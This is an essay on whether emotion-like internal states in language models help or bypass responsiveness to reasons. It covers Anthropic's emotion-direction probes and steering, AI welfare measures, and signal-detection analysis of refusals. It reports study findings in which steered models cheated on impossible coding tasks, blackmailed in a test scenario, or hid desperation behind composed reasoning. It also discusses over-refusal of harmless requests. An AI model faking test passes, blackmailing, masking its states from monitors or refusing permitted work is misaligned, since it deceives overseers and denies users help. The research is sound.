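Some states draw attention to a reason. Milona's *What "Values" Are Emotions About?* takes up Ronald de Sousa's idea that emotions control what strikes us as salient when we deliberate. Nobody can consider every fact, and a parent who feels uneasy because the house has gone quiet will go and look for the toddler. An active representation of alarm might likewise lead an assistant summarising a list of forty medicines to notice that one dose is ten times too high. These states help because the fact, once noticed, settles what to do. If the toddler is asleep, the parent goes back downstairs. A state can also hide reasons. Coates and Swenson observe that a depressed person may no longer see fine weather as a reason to go for a walk.

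A state can also carry an evaluation of the situation. A hiker's fear of a charging bear presents the bear as something to get away from. In Milona's view, emotions represent our own reasons to do things. He distinguishes this from merely being in contact with a reason, as someone can see a dogwood in the distance without seeing it as a dogwood. In an AI system, an evaluating state might mark a user's message as a threat, and the model would write the rest of its answer on that basis. Whether this helps depends on the evaluation's accuracy. If the state wrongly marks a novelist's question about how a fictional poisoner might escape suspicion as a threat, the assistant could reason flawlessly from that evaluation and still treat an innocent person as a criminal.

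Unease often prompts more deliberation. A surgeon uneasy about the number of sponges on the tray asks for a recount, and a coding assistant with a strong representation of uncertainty might run the tests again before reporting. This usually helps because the surgeon or assistant can reconsider the reasons before acting, but only if the extra deliberation is good. Huckleberry Finn deliberated about Jim and decided to turn him in, and an assistant could use the extra steps to write a better excuse for a faked test pass.

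The most charitable account of calm in the payroll case is probably that it removes interference. A woman with toothache snaps at her children, takes a painkiller, and is patient again. The painkiller gives her no new reason for patience. Calm may similarly weaken a pressure to pass the tests, which competes with the assistant's reasons for honesty. Such a state helps as long as what it removes is interference. The drunken soldier in Aristotle's discussion of courage has also lost his fear, but that fear was not interference, because it was a response to real danger.

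Other states push a choice in one direction regardless of the reasons. An examiner in a good mood gives every essay three extra marks, including the bad ones. An assistant with a strong representation of nervousness might refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. Such states bypass reasons because their influence is just as strong when the reasons favour the opposite choice. They do so only partly, since a strong enough reason can still outweigh that influence.

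The most extreme and clearest kind of bypassing state replaces choice altogether. A driver who sees a wasp on the dashboard jerks the wheel before considering anything. Similarly, if a representation of fear became so strong that a model gave the same refusal to every request, the model would refuse to explain how to boil an egg as well as how to make a nerve agent. It would be right to refuse the nerve agent request, but the state would still be bypassing its reasons.

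One state can play several of these roles, depending partly on its strength. Mild nervousness might draw an assistant's attention to a suspicious instruction hidden in a web page, whereas extreme nervousness might stop it from reading web pages at all. So we can only judge whether a state helps for a given strength and kind of situation.

### Tracking reasons and responding to them

Jones (2003), in *Emotion, Weakness of Will, and the Normative Conception of Agency*, observes that emotions sometimes alert us to real reasons that we cannot put into words, or even sincerely deny exist. She distinguishes tracking reasons from responding to them as reasons. Subsystems such as perception and emotion can track reasons, which roughly means detecting facts that matter. To respond to reasons, a person must also be disposed to stop relying on a subsystem if it became reasonable to believe that the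 subsystem was failing to track them. Someone who fears a growling dog can meet this condition without examining her fear, provided she would discount it if she learned that she had just taken a drug that causes anxiety.

The medicine list can illustrate the difference in an AI system. If the assistant's alarm rises with dangerous doses and falls with safe ones, the alarm tracks a reason. Suppose the user then explains that the patient is a horse. The assistant is responding to reasons, in something like Jones's sense, if it reconsiders in light of this, but not if it keeps urging the user to call an ambulance, however well its alarm usually tracks human overdoses.

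Silva (2022), in *Emotions and their Reasons*, argues that Jones's account fails in cases like Huck's. Huck believes that he should turn Jim in, which gives him at least some reason to distrust his feelings for Jim. If his self-monitoring works, he will notice the conflict and think it over. He may then either resolve it or keep his belief and act against it irrationally. If his self-monitoring does not work, he isn't responding to reasons by Jones's own criterion. Jones holds that acting against one's judgement can still be rational when properly working self-monitoring would have led one to distrust the judgement instead of the emotion. Silva replies that Huck's self-monitoring would then have to be working well and badly at once.

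That reply may be too quick, because people who are good at checking their feelings can still be bad at checking what they learned as children. But it seems strange to make Huck's response to Jim's humanity depend on how well Huck examines himself.

Silva instead looks for a direct relation between a fact and the emotion itself. If a friend stood you up because of a family emergency, the emergency is a reason not to be angry, since your friend has not wronged you. If getting angry would stop your friend from doing it again, that might be a reason to fake anger or try to work yourself up into it, but it would not justify the anger. Philosophers call this the wrong kind of reason. Silva thinks that only one narrow kind of consideration counts for or against each type of emotion, such as danger for fear and offence for anger. Actions are less restricted, since you might go to the opera for the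 music, for the company or to be seen.

On this view, an emotion can respond to reasons even when the person would disown it. Silva discusses a housewife who sincerely values her role and takes pride in it, but becomes angry about being confined to the home. Philosophers call this an *outlaw emotion* because it conflicts with a whole system of beliefs rather than just one. If her confinement really wrongs her, her anger is a response to that wrong, even if she never endorses the anger.

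By Silva's distinction, the fact that calm makes an assistant more honest is an excellent reason for an engineer to make the assistant calm, but it is the wrong kind of reason for the calm itself. The right kind would be something in the situation that calm fits. An experiment in which added calm improves honesty is therefore evidence that calm is useful, but it does not show whether the assistant's calm is ever a response to anything.

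Silva's account may apply only partly to language models. She takes an emotion to be a felt stance that reflects what the agent cares about, and she doubts that perceptions can respond to reasons, because a perception is not such a stance. If Goldenberg and Gross are right that models contain only abstract representations of emotional concepts, those representations may not be stances either. They could still track reasons, and a state that tracks reasons can help even if it doesn't respond to them in Silva's sense.

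Some philosophers would resist Silva's account even for people. Maguire (2018) argues that facts can make an emotion fitting but are not reasons for it, partly because they do not combine and compete as reasons do. Silva presents her account as a sketch and acknowledges a worry that it gives up the safeguard that self-monitoring provides when emotions go wrong.

Someone evaluating an AI system can use both accounts without choosing between them, because they concern different parts of the system. An assistant with a crude alarm that it checks carefully every time could easily be safer than one with a finely tuned alarm that it can't discount when the patient turns out to be a horse.

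### Integral and incidental states

Müller points out that the death of a dear friend and the vapour of onions can both bring tears, but only the death is a reason to weep. States that affect choices divide in much the same way. An *integral* state comes from features of the situation that matter to the choice, and an *incidental* state comes from somewhere else. A magistrate's anger is integral if it is caused by the cruelty of the offence, and incidental if it is caused by traffic on the way to court.

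Suppose an assistant is reviewing a contract and its representation of nervousness rises. The nervousness is integral if it rises because a clause lets the supplier change the price at will, and incidental if it is left over from a horror story the user pasted in earlier. Leftover emotions may be weaker in models than moods are in people, since Anthropic found that emotion representations are mostly local. When an engineer steers a model by adding the same amount of calm to everything it processes, the added calm is incidental because it doesn't depend on what the model is processing.

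An incidental state can discredit a judgement. In *Metaethics and emotions research* (2006), Jones considers people whose moral judgements come from hypnotically induced disgust. She argues that we can credit them with understanding moral concepts only if we suppose they would withdraw a judgement on learning that the disgust fully explained it. If the disgust had only led someone to look more closely at an act that really was cruel, they would not need to withdraw the judgement.

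For the same reason, an incidental state need not bypass reasons. A good night's sleep has nothing to do with the content of an exam, but it helps a student answer nearly every question. An integral state can still bypass reasons. Panic at a real fire is a response to the right feature of the situation, but it may make someone run past the extinguisher.

How much a state's source matters depends on what the state does. A state that carries an evaluation has to come from the thing it evaluates, or it will be accurate only by coincidence, but a state that removes interference can come from anywhere. Steered calm could therefore help the payroll assistant, but steered alarm could not be a reliable sign that a particular contract is dangerous, because the engineer would have added the same alarm to a harmless one.

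### Four hard cases

A man lies to his colleague about the sales figures, and she is justifiably angry. The next day he suggests a sensible change to the holiday rota, and she votes against it because she is still angry. She had a good reason to be angry, but her anger bypasses the reasons for and against the change. Similarly, suppose a user asks an AI assistant how to break into a neighbour's wifi. The assistant rightly becomes suspicious, and an hour later it refuses to help the same user with a cover letter. Nothing about the letter could have changed its answer. If the user had instead asked when the neighbour was usually out, the earlier request would have been relevant, and the lingering suspicion would have helped.

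Something similar happens when the original reasons were someone else's. Developers may have excellent reasons to train a model to refuse automatically when anyone asks for a nerve agent recipe, and that may well be the right policy. But the model does not weigh anything when it refuses, so the state that produces the refusal bypasses reasons, even though the developers had good reasons for training it.

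A constant push towards one kind of action can correct an opposite bias. Whether it then counts as helping depends on whether one judges the push alone or the whole system. Suppose an assistant ought to warn users whenever it estimates the chance of serious harm at more than 20 per cent, but it is so eager to please that it waits until the estimate passes 40 per cent. A constant level of nervousness lowers that threshold by 20 percentage points, so the assistant now warns users exactly when it should. The nervousness has the same effect in every case and does not improve the estimates. But the assistant now acts on reasons that it used to recognise and ignore, such as a 30 per cent chance of harm. It therefore seems right to call the nervousness a helping state, but only while the bias lasts. If later training removes the eagerness to please but not the nervousness, the assistant will warn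 users about any risk above zero.

Many states help in some situations and mislead in others. Coates and Swenson describe Tara, a wine snob who really does notice tannins, and Jared, who is generally responsive to reasons but learned few manners at home and misses reasons of etiquette. Responsiveness to reasons varies by domain, and so can a state's effect on it. Calm might help an assistant admit that a coding test is impossible to pass, but also make it slow to treat a message from a user with chest pains as urgent. Averaging the two effects would be a mistake, because a good record on coding tasks doesn't help the user with chest pains. Any judgement that a state is acceptable should specify the situations it covers, and someone deploying the assistant should check that its work stays within them.

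The last case is a state that tracks a correlate of the reason. An assistant's alarm might rise with words like "poison" and "overdose", which often accompany danger, instead of with danger itself. The assistant would then react to a question about keeping a dog away from poisonous plants and miss a dangerous request in bland technical language. But not every state of this kind can be disqualified, because people rely on correlates all the time, such as smoke as a sign of fire.

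Here the state's role matters most. If the word "poison" only makes the assistant look more closely, the assistant can notice that the question is about a dog, and the false alarm does little harm. If the word makes the assistant refuse, the correlate has replaced the reason. But even a state that only draws attention cannot help when the cue is missing, so the bland request may still get through.

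### Questions for a judge

Someone who has to classify a particular state can work through these questions:

- Which part does the state play in this choice, and at what strength?
- With the state held fixed, does the system act differently when the reasons differ?
- Does the system respond to those reasons better with the state than without it?
- If the state carries an evaluation, does it come from the thing it evaluates?
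- When the state's usual trigger and the real reason come apart, which of them does the system's behaviour follow?
- If there are good grounds to distrust the state, does the system stop relying on it?
- In what range of situations do these answers hold, and do they depend on a bias that later training might remove?

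## Finding the state from outside

An engineer can't answer these questions about the payroll assistant until she has found its calm and can tell when that calm is strong. With a person, she could offer a bet. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that someone who would rather win a dollar if it rains than a dollar if it snows presumably thinks rain is more likely. But a language model can't collect the dollar, and may not care about money if it could. Unlike a psychologist studying a person, though, the engineer can read every activation, change any of them, and restart the model with no memory of what came before.

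### Extracting a direction for an emotion

Anthropic used this access to look for emotion concepts in one of its models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers worked in five steps.

1. They listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate".
2. They had the model write paragraph-long stories in which a character experiences a given emotion. With 100 topics and 12 stories per topic, this gave 1,200 stories for each emotion.
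3. They recorded the model's activations on each story and averaged them from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
4. They averaged the results over all the stories for one emotion, then subtracted the average across all the emotions.
5. They recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the main patterns of variation there, and removed those patterns from each emotion's direction.

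Suppose each list of activations has only two numbers, and the averages are (4, 1) for calm stories, (1, 6) for desperate ones and (4, 2) for joyful ones. The average of the three is (3, 3), so the direction for calm is (4, 1) − (3, 3) = (1, −2). If neutral text varies mostly in the first number, perhaps because that number reflects how formal the writing is, the fifth step sets it to zero and leaves (0, −2). The same steps give (0, 3) for desperation, which points the opposite way.

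The subtraction in the fourth step removes whatever all the stories share, such as being short fiction about someone with feelings. It also makes the readings relative. The direction for calm describes how calm stories differ from the average emotional story, so a reading of zero doesn't mean that calm is absent. An engineer learns more by comparing two readings, such as those before and after a failed test.

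Neither subtraction removes features that calm stories share with each other but not with the other stories. If characters in calm stories spend a lot of time beside lakes, for example, the calm direction would partly represent leisure. There is a small hint of this in the results, because the tokens that the calm direction promotes most include "relax" but also "leis", presumably the start of "leisure". Anthropic accepts that the directions probably still reflect some incidental features of the stories. But the directions were generally strongest where a story expressed or implied the emotion, so they don't represent only the setting.

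Anthropic used the same directions to read emotions and to steer the model. These directions are close to a plain difference between averages, which Sadeghi and Becker found better for steering than for reading, so the readings may be noisier than necessary.

### Checking what the direction represents

The researchers then tested the directions on text that they had not used to make them. Across a large collection of documents and conversations, each direction was most active on passages that illustrated its emotion. The researchers also wrote twelve messages that implied an emotion without naming it. One, meant to evoke desperation, came from a user who had been unemployed for 18 months and had just received an eviction notice. They measured the directions at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the model's reply, and the expected emotion generally stood out.

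The model might only have learned which words go with which emotions, such as "eviction" with desperation. To test this, Anthropic wrote messages in which only a number changed. In one, a user reports having taken some number of milligrams of Tylenol (paracetamol) for back pain. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the reading for "afraid" rose and the reading for "calm" fell.

In a related pair of messages, a user who has taken either 1,000 or 8,000 mg feels great and wants help getting more. The early layers of the network showed no clear difference in emotion between the two. In later layers, where the model had combined the number with the rest of the message, the "terrified" reading was much stronger for the larger dose. The user isn't frightened in either version, so the reading can't simply reflect the user's mood. Of the results in these experiments, this is the closest to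 the imagined assistant whose alarm rises at a dangerous dose in a list of medicines.

The directions also relate to one another much as human emotions do. Fear lies close to anxiety, for example, and the main dimension along which the directions vary correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is. Anthropic treats this resemblance only as a sanity check, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same pattern.

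### Testing whether the direction affects choices

A direction could pass all these checks and still have no effect on what the model does. The researchers therefore wrote a list of 64 activities and asked the model which of two it would prefer, covering every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players based on who beats whom. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping someone defraud elderly people scored 583.

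They then measured how active each emotion was while the model read about each activity. Activity for "blissful" correlated with the Elo scores at 0.71, and activity for "hostile" at −0.74. To test whether the emotions affected the preferences, the researchers steered the model as it read the descriptions of half the activities and left the other half alone. Steering with "blissful" raised the Elo scores of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, an activity that had won half its contests against a rival would win about 77 per cent after the first change and about 15 per cent after the second. Across the 35 emotions they tried, the ones that best predicted preference also tended to shift it most when steered, with a correlation of 0.85.

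That last result is the most convincing, because a push that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to match the pattern of the earlier readings so closely. But the pushes were large, about half the typical size of the activations, and the model was choosing between descriptions without doing any of the activities. Steering a description with "blissful" may also just make the activity sound blissful. Better evidence that the directions affect conduct comes from experiments in which steering with desperation or calm changed how often the model blackmailed someone or cheated on a coding task.

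### Whose emotion it is, and for how long

A strong reading for desperation may reflect someone other than the assistant. In Anthropic's blackmail scenario, the desperation direction first became active while the model was reading a frightened executive's emails, and only later as it composed its own response. The model uses the same directions for the user, the assistant and fictional characters. It distinguishes the speaker's emotion from the other party's, but Anthropic found no significant representations used only for the assistant.

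So it matters a lot where in the text an engineer takes her reading. In eight conversations where the user's emotion was likely to differ from that of a suitable reply, readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with readings at the colon before the assistant's reply. Readings at the colon were also more closely correlated with the emotion in the reply (0.87) than readings at the end of the user's message were (0.59). An engineer who averaged calm over the whole payroll conversation would mix the developer's emotions with the assistant's.

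The directions mostly track the emotion of the moment, but earlier events can affect the readings. When a user mentioned that their marriage had been going badly, the "happy" reading stayed lower in the later layers while the model read an otherwise cheerful plan for an anniversary party. The model can also look back at earlier parts of a conversation, and may keep track of someone's emotions that way. But Anthropic found no sign of a mood that persists in the assistant's activations from one moment to the next. If the payroll assistant seems to grow less calm over a long afternoon of failed tests, the engineer should check by taking a reading before each reply.

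### Self-report, tone, behaviour and visible reasoning

Most people who use an assistant can't read its activations, so they have to infer its internal state from what it says about itself, how it writes, what it does, and any reasoning it shows.

Self-reports are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, discusses a study in which Ren and colleagues had models rate how happy a conversation had made them, and separately choose which of two conversations had made them happier. Across 42 models, the two sets of answers about happiness correlated moderately, at 0.47 on average, and they agreed more in more capable models. Williams observes that asking which experience made a model happier presupposes that it can be happy, and may lead it to play the part of something that can. Answers may also be unstable. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*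 (2025) combined verbal reports with tests of behaviour. In one of its two experiments, perturbations generally changed the models' responses, though some specific kinds of consistency remained.

Training can change what a model says without changing what it is disposed to do. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a few hundred pairs of preferred and rejected answers were enough to stop Google's Gemma model from expressing frustration when users kept rejecting its work. When a person stops complaining, that is usually some evidence that they feel better, but it is weaker evidence in a model whose developer has just trained it not to complain.

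Tone and visible reasoning can mislead in the same way. When Anthropic weakened a model's representation of calm during impossible coding tasks, the model cheated more, and its reasoning was full of capital letters and outbursts. Strengthening its representation of desperation increased cheating by just as much, but in some cases the reasoning read as composed and methodical. In those cases, the researchers knew the representation was strong because they had strengthened it, but a reader would have seen no sign of it in the text.

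A lack of emotional words is weak evidence that a state is absent. A state can influence which solution a model picks without influencing how it describes that solution, especially in coding, where most of the writing a model has learned from is fairly dry. Anthropic also warns that training a model not to express emotion might teach it to mask the representation instead of removing it.

Behaviour is harder to fake, but it usually has several possible explanations. Ren and colleagues also gave models a way to end a conversation, and the models tended to use it more in conversations of the kind they rated as unhappy. This could be something like escape from an unpleasant state. Williams points out that it could equally be a learned judgement that certain topics are inappropriate, which would lead a model both to end the conversation and to rate it as unhappy. The researchers didn't steer the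 models while keeping the conversation the same, so we can't tell from this result which explanation is right.

### Three tests

Since each kind of evidence can mislead by itself, Jhaveri and colleagues propose three tests that combine them. They designed the tests for *functional welfare*, meaning the welfare-like behaviour and dispositions that vary with a model's representation of how well it is meeting its goals. Their main example is frustration after repeated failure. The tests also work well for calm.

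The first is convergence: if a situation really induces the state, expressed emotion, self-report, internal readings and behaviour should all move in the expected direction. Jhaveri and colleagues pair each frustrating conversation with a control that has the same task and number of turns but nothing frustrating. An engineer could similarly test the payroll assistant by comparing two failed attempts with two successful ones.

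The second is prediction outside the setting that induced the state. A reading of calm that predicts honesty only on impossible speed tests may reflect something peculiar to those tests. If the same reading also predicts whether the assistant admits that it forgot to back up a database, it more likely measures something general. The probe's training data should not include examples of the behaviour it is meant to predict. Jhaveri and colleagues trained theirs on separate stories that described setbacks but contained no misbehaviour.

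The third test applies when a developer has trained a model to change the state. Suppose a company trains its assistant to be calmer, and internal readings of calm rise. The assistant now writes calmer replies and reads them back before writing the next one, so the readings might be higher only because the text is calmer. To rule this out, the engineer gives the old and new versions the same conversation, token for token, and compares their internal readings and what they do next. If the new version is calmer and more honest even after the old version's panicky replies, the training has changed more than its style.

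In their own trial, Gemma 3 27B passed the first two tests only in part, while the versions they had trained passed the third.

I would not treat a failure of convergence as proof that there is no state. Anthropic's desperate but composed model would partly fail the first test because its tone didn't change, yet its desperation is the kind of hidden influence an engineer needs to find. In the third test, the new version has to continue a conversation it would never have produced, so it may behave differently simply because the earlier replies don't sound like its own. I would also run the comparison using the new version's conversations.

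### When developers build both the model and the measure

Xiao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, doubt that agreement between measures of AI welfare can show much. Doctors validate a measure of depression or chronic pain partly by checking that it agrees with independent measures, but nobody designed the patient's body to score well on them. A developer can train a model to express distress or not to, and can also choose which signs count as distress. If all the measures depend on the same trainable network, their agreement may reflect only how the developer trained it.

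This objection also applies to internal readings. Xiao and colleagues cite evidence that a search for directions with large causal effects can find them even for control tasks unrelated to the phenomenon under study. Anthropic's directions are less open to this worry because the researchers got them by averaging over stories rather than by searching for whatever changed behaviour most. But a developer could still train a model until its calm readings looked good.

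They also complain that nothing in the world corrects a bad measure of welfare. When an algorithm led Michigan's unemployment agency to wrongly accuse more than 34,000 people of fraud, the resulting lawsuit forced changes to the algorithm. If a welfare score is wrong, a comparable failure may never come to light.

Jhaveri and colleagues reply that functional welfare, unlike welfare in the moral sense, exists only to the extent that it helps explain and predict what a model does. Anyone can therefore test a measure of it, and a measure that predicts nothing has failed. They concede that developers have some choice over what to measure. But they argue that if training changes all the relevant dispositions together, it has changed the state itself and not just the score. If training can remove one expression of the supposed state and leave everything else unchanged, they conclude that the state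 never existed.

The first part of this reply seems right, and it is enough for the payroll case. The engineer wants to know whether calm affects honesty. If the measure of calm is worthless, developers will sooner or later find that the assistant faked test results while apparently calm. Xiao and colleagues themselves accept that failures in use eventually expose bad measures of safety and capability.

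The last part goes too far. If a model stopped writing frustrated sentences but its internal readings still rose under pressure and still predicted cheating, it would be strange to conclude that there had never been a state. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that training may suppress the expression of a state while leaving the underlying dispositions in place and harder to detect. The conclusion should depend on whether the remaining measures still predict anything.

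The objection does give the engineer a good reason to use her probe carefully. If the company rewards the assistant during training for high calm readings, those readings will become poorer evidence of calm. She should keep some measures out of training and repeat her checks whenever the model changes.

### Standards borrowed from belief

Herrmann and Levinstein consider the similar problem of how to tell whether something inside a language model is like a belief. They propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

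- **Accuracy:** readings are correct on questions that the model should get right, such as whether Paris is in France.
- **Coherence:** readings stay the same when someone rewords a sentence, and fit together logically.
- **Uniformity:** one way of reading the representation works across subjects, such as geography and chemistry.
- **Use:** the representation affects what the model outputs.

Zare applies these conditions to Anthropic's emotion directions. The evidence for use is the strongest, because steering changes behaviour, but this shows only that the directions have effects and doesn't answer Goldenberg and Gross's objection. Coherence has partial support, since similar emotions have similar directions. Nobody has systematically tested whether the readings survive rewording, and it is unclear what logical consistency would mean for emotions, which don't entail one another. Uniformity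 is not yet established either. The same directions work for different speakers, but this doesn't show that they work across subjects. An engineer who takes a direction for calm from short stories and applies it to payroll code is assuming uniformity and should test it.

Zare thinks accuracy has no direct counterpart for emotions, because an emotion is not true or false in the way a belief is. If a belief probe indicates that a capable model thinks Paris is in Germany, a researcher can tell that the probe is probably at fault because she knows where Paris is. Emotion probes can't be checked this way, so Anthropic mostly had to compare its readings with what a person might feel in the same situation. If a model's calm worked differently from human calm, a good probe could look faulty.

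The nearest equivalent is appropriateness, or whether the emotion fits the situation. The philosophers discussed earlier who think fear presents something as dangerous would say fear can be mistaken, and in that sense the model's response to 8,000 mg of paracetamol was correct. But as with Zare's sets of appropriate states, someone has to decide which emotions fit before an engineer can measure how far the model departs from them.

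### Emotion, preference or belief

Even a direction that passes all these checks might represent something other than an emotion. Williams examines whether language models have *functional valence*, which means states that play the role of pleasantness or unpleasantness, whether or not the model feels anything. He considers Anthropic's work, the study by Ren and colleagues, and an experiment in which Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze of good and bad tiles.

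Williams argues that the states identified in all three studies meet some minimal conditions. They can be positive or negative, vary in strength, and respond to situations fairly systematically without anyone having to ask the model how it feels. But a preference or a belief could also meet these conditions. Han and colleagues found a direction that separated good outcomes from bad ones, and pushing the model towards the bad end made it doubt its answers, backtrack and refuse requests. They describe the direction as an estimate of how well the model is doing at its goals. Williams notes that a cool-headed chess player can keep track of how well they are doing without feeling pleasure or displeasure.

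The evidence on the more demanding conditions is thin or mixed:

- **Motivation:** pleasant states lead creatures to seek more of something, and unpleasant ones to seek less. Anthropic found that steering with either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain that behaviour.
- **A common scale for unlike options:** Williams thinks the best evidence comes from Gilg and colleagues, who changed a model's choices between tasks by steering along a direction for preference. It worked in Gemma 3 27B but not in a larger model, and removing the direction left Gemma's ordinary choices almost unchanged.
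- **Belonging to the one who has it:** Anthropic's directions apply equally to the assistant, the user and fictional characters, so they may be closer to beliefs about what someone feels.
- **Effects on thinking:** people in a bad mood tend to read ambiguous situations pessimistically. None of the three studies tested this.

Williams suggests experiments to fill these gaps. One would test whether a model, given unlabelled buttons that raise, lower or don't affect the supposed state, learns to press the one that works like a painkiller. Another would steer a model towards different personas and check whether its apparent pleasures changed to match. If they did, that would suggest the model was playing a role.

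Someone judging the payroll assistant needs to know whether its apparent calm is really a belief, because a belief, unlike calm, can supply a reason. She doesn't need to know whether the calm is pleasant. The direction for "afraid" in the paracetamol messages raises the same question. If it represents the fact that the dose is dangerous, then a model that acts on it is acting on a reason, and there may be no separate internal state to assess. If it represents fear, it might help the model act on that fact, or it might make the model cautious about everything.

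Researchers could steer the model along the "afraid" direction while a user describes a safe dose, then ask the model whether the dose is safe. If it correctly says yes but still urges the user to go to hospital, the direction is doing something other than representing the danger. If it calls the dose dangerous, the result is harder to interpret, because the direction could represent either danger or a fear that distorts the model's judgement.

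## Testing whether the state improves the response to reasons

An engineer who can measure and change the payroll assistant's calm can test whether it helps the assistant respond to reasons or bypasses them. Her test has to include functions that pass as well as functions that fail, because either kind of calm leads to an honest report when a function fails.

### Varying the state and the reason separately

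The test independently varies the strength of the state, which she can set by steering, and whether the reason for acting is present. In the payroll case, the action is reporting a failure, and the reason is present when the function really fails the speed test. She runs the assistant under weak and strong calm, each with many passing and many failing functions, and records how often it reports a failure in each of the four combinations.

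If she varied only the calm, she would learn that it changes what the assistant does, but not whether the change depends on the facts. Varying only the functions would show her how well the calm assistant responds to the facts, but she couldn't tell whether the calm affects that response. She needs to test at least two strengths of calm, and preferably several, including ones that occur in ordinary use, because a state's role can change with its strength.

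Varying only the reason takes care. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this with questions about household tools. A room is either very dry or dangerously wet, the available tool is either a humidifier or an industrial dehumidifier, and the model has to say whether using the tool would be wise. Answering any of the four questions requires the same knowledge of what each tool does and what each room needs. Knowing what a humidifier is for isn't enough, because the right answer changes with the room.

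### Sensitivity and threshold

Let *H* be the rate at which the system acts when the reason is present, and *F* the rate at which it acts when the reason is absent. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, turns these two rates into two other numbers:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- threshold: *c* = −(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)) / 2

The function *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1 and 16 per cent becomes about −1.

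The theory assumes that each case supplies some evidence for acting, and that the system acts whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off. The evidence varies from case to case, so the cases with the reason and the cases without it form two overlapping bell curves. Sensitivity (*d′*) is the distance between their peaks, measured in standard deviations. Threshold (*c*) is the distance from the midpoint between the peaks to the cut-off. If *d′* is zero, the system acts just as often without the reason as with it. The system acts readily when *c* is negative and holds back when *c* is positive.

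In an invented example, a company tests whether its assistant refuses harmful requests. At baseline, it refuses 80 per cent of harmful requests and 20 per cent of harmless ones. Since *z*(0.80) is 0.84 and *z*(0.20) is −0.84, *d′* is 1.68 and *c* is 0. Engineers then steer the assistant into two internal states, A and B.

| | Harmful requests refused (*H*) | Harmless requests refused (*F*) | *d′* | *c* |
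|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| State A | 95% | 50% | 1.64 | −0.82 |
| State B | 92% | 8% | 2.81 | 0 |

State A is a tilt, because it makes the assistant refuse more harmful and harmless requests alike without making it better at telling them apart. The engineers could have got almost the same result by lowering the baseline assistant's refusal threshold until it refused half of all harmless requests. State B makes the assistant refuse more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones, as a helping state should.

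A company that counted only harmful requests would choose state A, which refuses 95 per cent of them, over state B, which refuses 92 per cent. But in a test with 100 requests of each kind, A leads to 55 mistakes, compared with 40 at baseline and 16 in state B. If the company insisted on refusing 95 per cent of harmful requests, it could lower the threshold for refusal slightly in state B and would then refuse only about 12 per cent of harmless ones.

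The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because *z* is then infinite. The usual correction adds half a case to the number of times the system acted and one case to the total. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses this correction to score how well models predict their own refusals. Suppose the payroll engineer tests 100 failing functions and 100 passing ones, and calm leads the assistant to report every failure and no false ones. The corrected rates are 100.5/101 and 0.5/101, which give a *d′* of 5.16 and a *c* of 0. If calm instead makes the assistant report failure for all 200 functions, *d′* is 0 and *c* is −2.58. With only ten functions of each kind, the same perfect record would give a *d′* of 3.38, so she should compare conditions only when they contain equal numbers of cases.

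### Tilts in practice

Changes that look like improvements in judgement often only make a model readier to refuse or to answer. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models on harmful and harmless requests while varying the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They measured response bias as *c*, which is lower when a model is readier to refuse. Average *c* was 0.30 with prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 with prompts that stressed answering, and the difference went in the same direction in all 13 models. More explicit instructions also made the models readier to refuse, with *c* falling from 0.51 for vague prompts to 0.36 for prompts that specified what to do in doubtful cases. But *d′*, which measures how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones,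 hardly changed, going from 2.36 to 2.41. Someone who looked only at refusals of harmful requests would have concluded that the clearer instructions improved the models' judgement.

The kind of prompt had a small effect on sensitivity, with average *d′* ranging from at least 2.25 to 2.46, so a prompt can do more than shift an assistant towards or away from refusing. The measurements are also fairly rough. A small language model classified the responses, and a human rater who checked 105 of them agreed with 69 per cent of the final labels. The analysis groups together all responses other than refusals, so an assistant that sensibly asks what the user has in mind gets the same score as one that complies. An engineer has to decide in advance which responses count as acting.

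Overall accuracy can also hide a bias toward one choice. Dong and colleagues describe two models that scored 0.65 and 0.64 on a test of when to use a software tool. The first rarely used the tool, even when it should have, while the second used it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. They were about equally good at telling the cases apart, so the first needed a lower threshold for using the tool and the second needed a higher one.

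### Stakes and correlates

A tilt may still be worth having. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, state A would be better than the baseline whenever helping with one harmful request was more than twice as bad as wrongly refusing a harmless one. In ordinary use, harmful requests are probably much rarer. If they make up 1 in 100, then out of 10,000 requests state A would stop 15 more harmful ones than the baseline and wrongly refuse 2,970 more harmless ones, or 198 for every extra harmful request stopped. That many wrong refusals would be well justified if the harmful requests are for help with nerve agents, but not if they are for insulting poems. Gupta and Tanwisuth likewise suggest that developers set the threshold according to the relative harm of the two mistakes.

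The value of a tilt also depends on where the system starts. When Dong and colleagues made models readier to act, accuracy rose in those that had been too cautious and mostly fell or stayed about the same in those that had been too ready. The constant nervousness that stops an over-eager assistant from giving warnings too late is also a tilt, and it is worth having only while the assistant remains over-eager.

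A state can raise sensitivity without improving the response to reasons, because the system may be following something that only correlates with the reason. For example, if the word "poison" appears in most of the harmful requests in a test and few of the harmless ones, a state that makes the assistant react more strongly to that word will raise *d′*.

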